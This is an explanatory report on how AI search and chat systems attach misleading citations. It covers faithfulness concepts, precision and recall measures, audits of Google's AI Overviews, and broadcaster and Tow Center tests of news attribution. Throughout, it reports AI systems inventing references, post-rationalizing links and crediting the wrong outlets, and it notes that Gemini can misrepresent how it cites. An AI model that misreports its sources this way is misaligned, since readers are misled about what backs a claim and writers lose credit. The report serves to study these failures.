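# Misleading citations in AI-generated text: how they overstate or understate the link to a source

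## What a citation in AI-written text tells its reader

ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's AI Overviews and similar services answer questions in prose and cite sources. Each runs on a large language model, software that produces text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue. The sources may appear as numbered links after a sentence, as the name of a newspaper within it, or as a reference at the end. Each of these is an attribution, a signal that the text comes from or is based on a source. Readers are used to citations in scholarship and journalism, where a writer who cites a work has normally read it. A language model can produce the same kind of citation in several ways, some of which don't involve reading the source. A citation is misleading if it gives readers the wrong idea of how the text and the source are connected, even if the text is true.

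*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gives an example in which a search service that replies with a written answer is asked about the latest discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope. The answer has three sentences. The first describes the telescope's purpose, looking into the dust clouds where stars and planets form, and has no link. The second credits Webb with the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system and with a picture of the Pillars of Creation, a star-forming region, and links to a NASA page and a CNN page. The third mentions a plan to study the next object that arrives from interstellar space and links to another NASA page.

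That last page fully supports its sentence, though its link looks the same on screen as the other two. The CNN page covers the Pillars of Creation, so it supports part of the second sentence. The first NASA page reports that researchers used Webb to confirm a planet's existence, which is different from taking the first picture of one, so the audit scored it as no support.

### Four inferences

A reader may draw four conclusions from such links:

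1. The source exists and is the one named.
2. It supports the sentence, meaning that it contains what the sentence states.
3. The system used it, meaning that the source helped cause the sentence.
4. No important source is missing.

The first conclusion fails when a model invents a reference. Early chatbots without search often did this. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which ChatGPT's answers were correct or partly correct about 50.6% of the time, but only 14% of the references it suggested existed. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) notes that invented sources are relatively easy to spot. A swap, in which the system takes a claim from one real document and attributes it to another real one, is harder to catch.

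Wallat and colleagues illustrate the next two failures with a question about the capital of Germany. Suppose a system has two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and one praising Berlin's nightlife. If the answer "Berlin" links to the nightlife page, the citation fails on support, although the page is real and the answer is right. A link to the page that names Berlin as the capital passes on support but may still fail on use, because the model could have answered from its training and then attached a page that seemed to fit. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Their formal definition of a faithful citation requires that the document both support the statement and cause the model to make it. The reader sees the same sentence and link whether or not the model used the document. Asking the system is not a reliable way to find out, since Google's *Learn about responses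 from Gemini Apps* includes a warning that its Gemini assistant can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources.

The companies' technical documentation shows how sources go missing from citations. OpenAI tells developers who build on its search tool that inline citations "show only the most relevant references", while a separate field lists every address the model consulted, often a longer list. xAI's *Citations* describes a similar split for the agents that developers build with its tools. A reader who sees only the inline links can't see the rest. Some of those pages deserve no credit, since a system can open a page and find nothing useful in it, so the pages that shaped the answer are probably a smaller set than the full list.

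Text that shaped the model during training is even harder for a reader to identify. Researchers do try to trace a model's behavior to particular parts of its training data, but Li and colleagues point out that the data is often too large to inspect manually. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from training should either cite itself or omit the citation. That is a sensible way to avoid false credit, but a missing citation can correctly indicate that the system looked nothing up and still leave out the people whose writing the model learned from.

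The first three failures overstate the link to a source, because the attribution implies more support or use than there was. The fourth understates the link, because a source supported or shaped the text more than the attribution shows, or isn't mentioned at all. One mistake can do both, as when a system takes a fact from a local newspaper and credits a national one. This overstates the text's link to the national paper and understates its link to the local one.

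Researchers disagree about whether a model's use of a source should matter at all. *Citation Failure* (2025) takes the goal of citations to be corroborative attribution, which means that the source supports the statement. It treats contributive attribution, the effect of a document on the output, as a related but distinct problem. There is a good case for this, because someone who opens the link to check a date needs a page with the right date on it, whether or not the model read that page first. Wikipedia's verifiability rule, from which Liu, Zhang and Liang took their term, likewise requires only that the provided sources fully support a statement.

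Wallat and colleagues argue the other side for law and medicine, where documents are complex and a quick check of support can go wrong. Readers in these fields rely on the assumption that the system worked from the cited judgment or trial, and post-rationalization makes that assumption unfounded. Whether the system used the source also matters to anyone who wrote it and wants credit. Support is therefore enough for a reader who will open the page and can judge it, but many readers will not open it and must depend largely on the third inference.

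### Three ways to attach a citation

How much a link can reveal about whether the system used the source depends on when the system attached it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes searching first and then citing as the standard approach in commercial models. In the underlying method, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and then writes its answer with their text as part of its input. Google, which also calls this grounding, applies it to its search index and may run several related searches at once. For a question about a weedy lawn, these might cover herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The system can still use what it learned in training, so a sentence may draw on the documents, the training or both, and its wording doesn't show how much came from each.

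Some systems answer from the model's training knowledge and then search for pages that match. Google's Gemini had a "Double-check response" button that ran a search on a finished answer, highlighting statements in green where it found similar content and in orange where it found differing content or none. Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* says that a link beside a green statement is "not necessarily" what Gemini used. Google uses even looser wording in the newer *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, which says that links may include content "related to parts of" the response.

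If a system searches for a page only after writing a sentence, the search cannot have informed that sentence, so the link is not evidence that the page was used. (The model may have seen the page in training, but the link would not show that either.) Some systems then revise the answer to fit what they found, in which case the page does shape the revised wording. Pages found this way can still support the claims they are attached to, provided that the system matches them well. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) identifies the main risk as the checker wrongly approving an unsupported claim, which leaves the original error in place with a link attached.

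**Fetching documents, writing, then adding citations.** The model has the documents in view as it writes, but a later step adds the citations. Google Research used this sequence to make training examples for a system named AGREE. Google Research's *Effective large language model adaptation for improved grounding* describes how a retriever fetched passages from sources such as Wikipedia, a model wrote responses without citations, and a second model, which judges whether a passage supports a claim, helped add the citations. The writing model could have used the documents, since it had them. But the later step tests only whether a passage supports a claim, so it can cite a passage that the writing model ignored and omit one that it relied on. Wallat and colleagues describe a version in which the citations come from a fresh search, independent of the documents that the model saw. They class these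 citations as unfaithful by design, along with those from the write-first method.

Google's account of its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, seems closest to this second pattern. As Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, the model receives snippets from ranked results, composes the response from what it found, and then links to pages that support the information, which Google calls corroboration. Google also considers page layout and the diversity of the set when choosing which supporting links to display. So a page can support an Overview, and perhaps inform it, without being linked. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, had pressed for this kind of disclosure. Its *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to explain by December 3, 2026 how it selects publishers' content for attribution.

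Some systems write the text and its citations together, with the fetched documents in view. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* places Perplexity and ChatGPT's search mode in this group. Of the arrangements described so far, this one has the best chance of producing citations that reflect which sources the model used, but according to both *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) and Wallat and colleagues, it doesn't guarantee this. The model predicts the link just as it predicts the rest of the text, so it can attach a plausible link to a sentence it would have written without that source. When no documents are fetched, the same procedure produces invented references like those of the early chatbots.

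In a stricter variant, the system selects passages first and then writes only from those. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* attributes this approach to Claude's search mode. It makes unsupported claims less likely, though a bad selection still affects the answer. The Berlin problem also remains, because a model given the right passage may write a sentence that it would have written without it.

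Experiments with small models show that a citation can name the right document without quoting the passage that supports the claim. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, asked two openly available models to name a document after each claim and quote the supporting passage. On a set of biomedical questions, one of them, Qwen3-8B, scored 58 out of 100 for citing the right documents and 6 for quoting the right passages. The second score is harsh because it depends on overlap in wording. The team also found that 81.8% of citations on those questions went to the first two of five documents, which suggests that position in the list influences the choice of source. Larger commercial models may well do better.

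A reader usually cannot tell which method produced a finished answer, and even specialists have disagreed about this. Li and colleagues listed Bing Chat, Microsoft's 2023 search assistant, among systems that answer first and search afterwards. Liu, Zhang and Liang described the same product as writing from retrieved content.

### Citation precision and recall

Support is easier to measure than use, because a person can compare a sentence with the cited page without access to the model. The two standard measures come from the audit that supplied the telescope example. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing support whose citations fully support them. Liu and colleagues counted every statement about the outside world as needing support, even "The Pope is Catholic", and exempted only things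 like a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

Partial support needs a rule of its own. Suppose a sentence lists two health benefits of cycling and each of its two links covers one. Neither link is sufficient, but together they back the whole sentence, so both count toward precision. A partly supporting link earns nothing if the sentence remains unsupported in the end or if another link already covers all of it. As a formula,

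precision = (F + P) / N

where F is the number of fully supporting citations, P the number of partly supporting ones that qualify under this rule, and N the number of all citations. The telescope answer scores 1/3 on precision and 1/3 on recall, since only the last link and the last sentence pass.

A made-up answer with four sentences and five citations shows what the two figures leave out.

| Sentence | Citations | Do they support it? |
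| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | A does |
| 2 | B, C | B does, C does not |
| 3 | D, E | Neither does |
| 4 | None (the system took it from page F) | No citation to judge |

Two of the five citations, A and B, support their sentences, so precision is 2/5. Two of the four sentences, the first and second, have full support, so recall is 2/4. The useless citation to C lowers precision but doesn't change recall, because B already supports the second sentence.

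The scores stay the same if the answer's text is fixed but its history changes. The model might have read A and written the first sentence from it, or written the sentence from training knowledge and found A in a later search. Precision is 2/5 and recall 2/4 in both cases. The fourth sentence likewise counts as one unsupported sentence whether the model copied it from F, recalled it from training or made it up. Adding a link to F would raise precision to 3/6 and recall to 3/4, but so would adding a link to another page, G, with the same information, even if the system had never opened G. The scores reflect the fourth sentence's missing citation, but not whether the model used F.

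The measures can also overrate an answer on the very thing they are meant to measure. Wallat and colleagues describe a question about how long Gabby, a character in the novel *The Choice*, was in a coma. The answer attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", which merely repeat or restate the question, and none to "three months", the information the user wanted. If a scorer averages over citations, the five easy ones can hide the missing one.

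Liu and colleagues applied their measures to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat in February and March 2023, with 1,450 queries per system and 34 human annotators. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (precision). Results varied widely between systems. YouChat's recall was 11.1%, while the other three averaged 65%. Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5%. These figures are weak evidence about current products.

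The annotators also rated how helpful each answer seemed, and the engines' ranking was nearly the reverse of their ranking by citation precision. YouChat had the lowest precision and the highest helpfulness rating, while Bing Chat was rated lowest. The reported correlation is −0.96, but it rests on only four data points, one per engine. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that an engine that copies closely from its sources cites them accurately but may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution and linked them accurately. The audit did not test whether sentences were true, so a sentence with an accurate citation could still be false if the source was wrong, and an uncited sentence could be correct.

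### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the reliability of the text or its sourcing. Overtrust is more confidence than that reliability warrants, and undertrust is less. With precision at 74.5%, a reader who takes every link as proof overtrusts about one link in four, while a reader who dismisses them all undertrusts the other three. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a review of Gemini's interface, uses the phrase "appropriate reliance" for a related design goal that source displays and the double-check colors might foster.

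A reader who is 75% confident in every citation matches the 2023 figure on average but still can't tell which ones are bad. To do better, the reader has to adjust that confidence for each system and each sentence. The reader also has to judge separately whether the sentence is true, whether the cited page supports it, and whether the system worked from that page.

Overstated links would tend to make readers trust a claim too much, and understated ones can make a sound claim look like a guess. Experiments would have to measure how strongly readers react. The telescope answer could mislead readers in both ways. A reader who goes by the presence of links will trust its second sentence, which its two links together don't support, more than its first, which has no link and gives an ordinary description of what the telescope is for.

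## Google's AI Overviews: correct answers whose links do not support them

Many people now see AI-written citations without choosing to, because Google shows AI Overviews by default. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) puts the audience at 2.5 billion people a month. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025. In that time, Overviews spread from 7 countries to 229, and the share of US queries that showed them rose from 42% to 67%.

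How often an overview appears depends heavily on the search. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) found overviews for 51.5% of 5,000 queries typed by real users. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected trending searches in spring 2026, about half of them on sports, and found overviews for only 13.7%. Among the trending searches phrased as questions, the rate was 64.7%.

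In April 2026 The New York Times published a test of whether Google's AI Overviews are accurate and whether their links support them. Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, ran the test at the newspaper's request. Most of the answers were correct, but more than half of the correct ones included something the linked sources did not support.

### How Oumi ran the test

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published with *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Each has a single answer that should not change over time. Ortiz (2026) explains in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that a question qualified only if it led one of two older OpenAI models to make something up.

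*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi collected the overviews and their sources. Oumi's software entered each question into Google through an automated browser, expanded the overview and took a screenshot, which a second program converted to text. Oumi's software then downloaded the cited pages. Google's links often point to a particular passage on a page, called a text fragment, which the software also extracted.

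Two AI models graded the overviews. GPT-5 compared each one with SimpleQA's answer key, and HallOumi++, a claim checker that Oumi has not released, assessed whether the cited text supported each claim. Staff checked a small sample by hand.

One judge checked only whether the overview answered the question correctly, while the other checked whether the links supported every claim in it. For a question about when a museum opened, an overview that gave the right year and the wrong street would count as "correct". It would not count as "fully supported" if the links confirmed the year but didn't mention the street.

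Oumi could grade 1,609 overviews from February 2026, when Google was using Gemini 3. About 91% were correct. Of all the graded overviews, 630 (39%) were correct with every claim supported by the cited text, and 842 (52%) were correct but had at least one unsupported claim. The overviews made 4,876 claims, about three each, and the cited text supported 67% of them. This per-claim rate is closer to citation recall than the per-overview rate is.

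The newspaper's article, which the Miami Herald also ran as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, gives examples of wrong answers. When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. The answer linked to a Facebook page that didn't give the date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A reader who opened all three could have learned that the date was in doubt but not which year was right.

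Another overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joining the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the organization's list, which includes him.

### From Gemini 2 to Gemini 3

Oumi had run the same test in October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2. The Miami Herald version reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% and that both rounds "focused on 4,326 Google searches". SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, but Oumi's results for Gemini 3 include only 1,609 overviews. The two rounds may have produced usable overviews for different questions, so the better comparison uses the 158 questions for which Oumi had reliable data from both rounds.

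| Result on the 158 shared questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while fully supported correct answers fell from 52% to 38%. Correct answers without full support therefore rose from 37% to 56%. In Oumi's chart, these are shares of all 158 questions, but the Miami Herald version and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* both give 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers. As shares of the correct answers, the figures are 42% (37/89) and 60% (56/94), so both articles slightly understated the problem, though they were right that it grew.

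Across the 158 questions, the newer overviews gave about eight more correct answers, which could be chance. About 22 fewer overviews were fully supported by their links, which is harder to attribute to chance. The cause of that drop is unclear. Webb suggests that newer models trained to reason at length may hallucinate more. But Google could also have changed how it picks links, or the newer overviews might have made more claims, giving each overview more chances to include an unsupported one.

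### Does a bad link mean a wrong answer?

Oumi's figures for individual claims can be used to calculate how well a source's support for a claim predicts that the claim is correct. Each cell in the table below is a share of all 4,876 claims.

| | In a correct overview | In an incorrect overview | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supported claims | 63% | 4% | 67% |
| Unsupported claims | 29% | 4% | 33% |

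Correct overviews contained 63 of the 67 supported claims (94%) and 29 of the 33 unsupported claims (88%). Across all 100 claims the share was 92%, so finding that a link failed would lower a reader's estimate that the overview was correct by only about four points. The risk of a wrong answer was twice as high for unsupported claims as for supported ones, 12% versus 6%, but still small. In this sample, a bad link seldom signaled a wrong answer, but it mostly left readers without a way to check the answer. Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, made a similar point to the Times: "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?"

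These percentages are less reliable than they would be with 4,876 independent claims, because claims from the same overview share a topic, a set of links and a single verdict on correctness. An overview with nine claims also counts nine times. GPT-5 graded only the answer to the question, so 88% is not the chance that an unsupported claim is true. The wrong street in the museum example would count as an unsupported claim in a correct overview.

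The result also depends on how often overviews are correct. Half of the claims in incorrect overviews lacked support (4/8), compared with 32% in correct ones (29/92). If those rates held for a harder set of questions, where only 60% of claims came from correct overviews, 49% of unsupported claims and 67% of supported claims would come from correct overviews. A link that doesn't support its claim would then be a more useful warning that the overview is wrong.

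### How far to trust the figures

The share of fully supported overviews depends partly on their length, because a single unsupported claim disqualifies an overview. Xu and colleagues, who have no connection to Oumi, checked 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews and found 89% supported. But only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim, because they averaged about 13 claims each. Oumi found a similar share of fully supported overviews, 39%, even though it found only 67% of individual claims supported.

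This standard also treats a side detail missing from the linked pages the same as a missing answer, and Oumi's published results don't separate the two. HallOumi++ has finer labels, including "inferred" and "common knowledge", but Webb doesn't explain which of them counted as unsupported.

Oumi's handling of links probably made the results look worse. It kept only overviews in which every link led to a text fragment its software could find. It then assumed that Gemini had worked only from those fragments and each page's title and address, so a claim confirmed further down the same page could fail. Xu and colleagues used the full text of the pages, which may explain part of their higher rate. Leaving out the other overviews could have shifted Oumi's result in either direction.

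Webb acknowledges that Gemini may also have used text that Google didn't show. This weakens Oumi's description of the unsupported third of claims as "hallucinated", since some could have come from uncited pages, but the displayed links still don't support those claims.

The hand check covered only 25 overviews, all of them accurate. It found that HallOumi++ made one type of error about 3% of the time and never made the other. At three claims per overview, that is about two mistakes in 75 claims. The check did not test how HallOumi++ handles inaccurate overviews.

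A later comparison gives more reason for caution. Agnoli and colleagues tested the public version of HallOumi against human coders on 100 statements. They disagreed on 19, and in 16 of those the humans found support that the model had missed. HallOumi passed 76.1% of the statements that the humans considered supported and 9.1% of those they didn't. If HallOumi++ made errors at the same rates, the true share of supported claims, s, would satisfy

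0.67 = 0.761s + 0.091(1 − s)

which gives s ≈ 0.86. HallOumi++ is a newer model and may well be more accurate, so 86% is only an illustration. But it shows that an overly strict judge could account for much of the gap between Oumi's 67% and the 89% that Xu and colleagues found.

Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result, because a finding that Google's links often fail to support its answers is good advertising for a claim checker. Webb's article promotes the company's platform and offers free credits. Outsiders also can't rerun the test exactly, because HallOumi++ is unreleased. The figures may still be right, but these concerns make the independent audits more valuable.

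### Google's objections

Google responded that the study had "serious holes". A Google spokesperson told the Times that SimpleQA contains incorrect answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. In a fuller statement in Ortiz's article, Google also said that Oumi used one AI to grade another.

The complaint about incorrect answers has some basis. Google prefers its own revision of the benchmark, described in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). The revision cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000, mostly for reasons other than errors, such as removing near-duplicates and balancing topics. Two steps dealt with questions whose sources conflicted, and they removed 12% of the questions left at that stage, reducing the set from 1,218 to 1,073.

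Oumi replies that Gemini models score about the same on both versions. The paper's figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro support this, at 55.1% on the original and 55.6% on the revision. Those scores measure a model's own knowledge, so they are only indirect evidence about a search product. In any case, a faulty answer key could distort the 91% figure for correctness but not the 67% figure for support, because HallOumi++ compared claims with the linked text, not the key.

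Webb defends the use of an AI judge by arguing that any measurement has errors, that a hand-checked sample can estimate them, and that Google uses judge models too. This argument is reasonable in principle, but it relies heavily on just 25 overviews.

The hardest objection to answer is that the questions are unrepresentative. OpenAI selected them because a model got them wrong, so people probably see a lower error rate in everyday searches. Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this point was "somewhat valid". He also defended outside testing, and said that researchers had to use the ordinary search page because Google offers them no better access.

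The choice of questions matters most for the article's claim that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make 51 million of them wrong. This assumes that every search produces an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. Grossman and colleagues found overviews on 51.5% of real users' queries, which would lower the figure to about 26 million. Xu and colleagues found them on 13.7% of trending searches, which would lower it to about 7 million. Both estimates still use the error rate from the hard SimpleQA questions.

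Google prints a warning under each overview that AI can make mistakes. A German court has nevertheless held the company liable for false answers in the overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

### Later measurements

Google has released newer models since Oumi's test, and two other teams have measured support, each in its own way.

| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
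| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overviews from | February 2026 | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Questions | SimpleQA | Trending searches | Health questions |
| Text checked | Linked passages | All pages the overview cites | Pages cited for that statement |
| Judge model | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | Public HallOumi |
| Supported | 67% | 89% | 47%, or 57% after correction |

The September study used 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set with grading criteria written by physicians. In one, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages. Correcting for HallOumi's strictness raised the share of supported statements from 47% to 57% (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). Another 21% of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

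The audits in the table used different questions and scoring rules, so their results do not establish a decline over 2026. Xu and colleagues found 95% of health claims supported, but they had only 74 health overviews, from trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues estimated 57% for health claims, using questions that averaged 44 words, many of them taken from longer conversations. If an overview cites the right page but attaches the link to the wrong sentence, the claim passes in the spring audit and fails in the September one.

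The spring audit couldn't read social media pages. If every claim those pages might support were counted as supported, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11% to about 5%.

The health study also found almost no correlation (0.01) between the share of supported statements and the physicians' score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without citations scored 40% of the available points, compared with 39% for those with citations. These results fit the calculation from Oumi's claims, although the two tests measure different things. In the health study, 89% of the lost accuracy points were for missing content, and a reader can hardly tell from a link that the overview has left something out.

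Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have answered from its training, or written the answer first and then looked for matching pages. They note that they can't use their data to distinguish these explanations from others, such as flaws in the sources themselves.

All three measurements predate the current model. On November 12, 2026, Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default in AI Mode, its conversational search, and began using it for the hardest AI Overview questions (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*). Google promises "better link discovery" (Stein, 2026, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*). That could make links easier to find without making them support more of the text.

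## AI news answers: claims credited to the wrong outlet

An AI answer to a news question can name an outlet in its text as well as link to one. In June 2025 CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, asked Google's Gemini how the recent Los Angeles fires had started. The answer listed the main factors "according to CBC News" and credited CBC with the view that climate change had made the fires more severe. One of its five links went to the American broadcaster NPR, and none went to CBC. CBC's staff could trace the statements only to experts the broadcaster had interviewed.

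The audits of AI Overviews tested whether linked pages supported the text. In the CBC case, the answer would credit the claim about climate change to the wrong outlet even if NPR's page fully supported it. The answer overstates its link to CBC and, in its wording, understates its link to NPR. Two 2025 studies looked for this kind of error. In one, journalists graded answers to news questions, and in the other, testers gave search tools a passage from an article and asked where it came from.

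### How the broadcasters graded the answers

The CBC example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC and coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The team didn't choose them to trip up the assistants. It left out AI Overviews, which often didn't appear for news questions.

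Journalists at the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers on five criteria: accuracy (including the accuracy of quotations), sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing, and context. They did not know which assistant had produced each answer. An issue counted as significant if it had a material effect, such as an error that could mislead the reader. For sourcing, the journalists judged whether the sources supported the claims, and they also counted the lack of a link to a specific page as a significant problem.

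Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 31% had a significant problem with sourcing.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, apart from quotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

Gemini produced 483 of the 848 answers with significant sourcing problems. Without it, the overall rate would fall from 31% to 18%. Gemini had the fewest answers with significant factual errors, although its misquotations brought it level with the others. As with the AI Overviews, poorly sourced answers could still be factually correct.

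Missing links account for much of Gemini's 72% rate of significant sourcing problems. About 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. That leaves about 30% that had a link but still had a significant problem, or roughly half of its answers with links (30/58). The BBC found a similar rate for Gemini in its own results, 47%, and only one of the answers it graded lacked a link.

The journalists also found that 54% of Gemini's answers made incorrect or unverifiable claims about sources, typically using a phrase like "according to RTVE and other sources" with either no link or a link to a different source. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The 54% may include some correct credits, because Gemini could have used the named outlet's work without linking to it.

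The broadcasters began each question with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which may have contributed. EBU suggests that Gemini may have complied in its wording only. People who don't name an outlet might see far fewer false credits. But the other three assistants received the same instruction and rarely responded this way, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The graders worked for organizations with a stake in the outcome, since the EBU wants more control over how AI companies use its members' work and is asking regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names guards against favoring one company, but not against being too strict with all of them. The share of answers with significant sourcing problems ranged from 14% at one broadcaster to 51% at another. Differences in language and in how strictly the journalists graded may explain some of that range. Project teams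 did check that clear evidence supported each significant issue.

### What the sourcing errors looked like

*News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), the study's companion guide, divides sourcing failures into 14 types. Some concern the quality of a source, such as a satirical column presented as fact. Others mislead readers about whose reporting they are getting.

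The simplest of these is an invented link, which overstates the connection to a source completely because the source does not exist. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why people hate Tesla, ChatGPT cited RTP articles that RTP's online team confirmed did not exist. Norway's NRK also found invented links to its site. It worried that readers who reached an error page on a polarizing topic might think NRK had removed a story without explanation.

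An assistant can also name a real outlet but misreport what it published. When GPB, Georgia's public broadcaster, asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity said that GPB's website, 1tv.ge, had no information about this, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". The answer overstated its link to the source by treating a lack of coverage as a denial.

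AI answers can also credit an outlet with someone else's opinion, an error that is less obvious. Copilot attributed a claim about climate change and fire risk to "an analysis by ZDFheute", the news service of the German broadcaster ZDF, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. The attribution overstates ZDF's role and understates Barnes's. Someone who checked only whether the claim appeared on ZDF's page could miss the mistake.

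Finland's Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that give the impression of thorough research but don't support the claims. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT about China's exports, the answer gave precise figures and cited two sources, but many of the numbers were in neither, so the citations overstated the support for them. SRF's journalist couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had made up the numbers or taken them from somewhere else. If it had taken them from another page, the answer also failed to credit that page.

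Syndication can also lead to wrong credit, because news organizations often publish articles supplied by an agency or another outlet. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" and cited articles that came almost entirely from news agencies. RTBF's bylines had credited the agency AFP, but Perplexity's answer did not. Readers would overestimate RTBF's part in the reporting and not learn of AFP's.

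A citation to a syndicated copy can pass every test of whether the source supports the claim, because the copy contains the same facts as the original. It can also pass a test of whether the system used the source, if the system read that copy. The citation correctly identifies the page but leaves out whoever did the reporting. To catch this, a checker would have to trace the article to its origin, which neither citation precision nor citation recall requires.

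Assistants also understated links by denying that an outlet had covered a story. Perplexity's answer to RTP's question about Tesla stated that RTP had no information on the subject, but RTP had published several articles about it.

### Asking search tools to identify an article

The broadcasters' journalists could tell that a claim was missing from a cited page, but usually not where the assistant had found it. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar avoided that problem in a test for Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism by starting with articles whose origin they knew. Columbia Journalism Review published their report, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in March 2025.

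Testers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, making 1,600 queries. The tools had to supply the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The testers chose only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results, so the task was easy with an ordinary search engine.

The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. The published article gives overall error rates for only some of the tools and other results for the rest.

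| Tool | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 37% of answers incorrect |
| ChatGPT | 134 of 200 articles (67%) wrongly identified |
| Grok 3 | 94% of answers incorrect |
| DeepSeek | Wrong source credited for 115 of 200 excerpts (58%) |
| Gemini | One completely correct answer |
| Copilot | Declined more queries than it answered |

The other two tools were Perplexity Pro and Grok 2. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, identified more articles correctly than the free versions but also gave more wrong answers, mainly because they declined less often.

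Most of the tools gave wrong answers without any sign of doubt. ChatGPT never declined to answer. It made errors in 134 of its 200 responses but expressed uncertainty in only 15 of the 200, so at least 119 of the errors (89%) came without a warning.

The test also counted an answer as partially incorrect if it identified the right article but gave a bad URL, so not every wrong answer named the wrong outlet. This probably contributed to Grok 3's 94% error rate, since 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages, and it often invented a URL for an article it had correctly identified.

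The test also differs from ordinary use. Someone who asks why a politician resigned can get a good answer from any of dozens of articles. In the Tow Center's task, only one article is right and the tool has to match exact wording, so a search for the topic may bring up another outlet's report on the same event. An assistant answering an ordinary question can also start from pages it has just fetched, so it already has their addresses. The error rates therefore don't measure how often everyday news answers credit the wrong outlet, but they do show that when the tools couldn't find a source, they usually named one anyway.

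Some failures to find an article were reasonable, because several publishers blocked the crawlers that the tools use to collect web pages. Columbia Journalism Review expected the tools to decline to answer in those cases, but they often guessed. The testers ran each excerpt only once per tool, and a second run could have produced different answers.

Blocking a crawler did not always keep a publisher's work out of the results. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT still cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article. ChatGPT may have read only that copy, so the link could have accurately shown its source, but USA Today still lost control of its article and the credit for it.

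Commercial agreements with publishers didn't reliably prevent misattribution. The Texas Tribune had a partnership with Perplexity, but Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies for three of the Tribune's ten excerpts. ChatGPT identified only one of the ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, although the paper's owner had a content deal with OpenAI.
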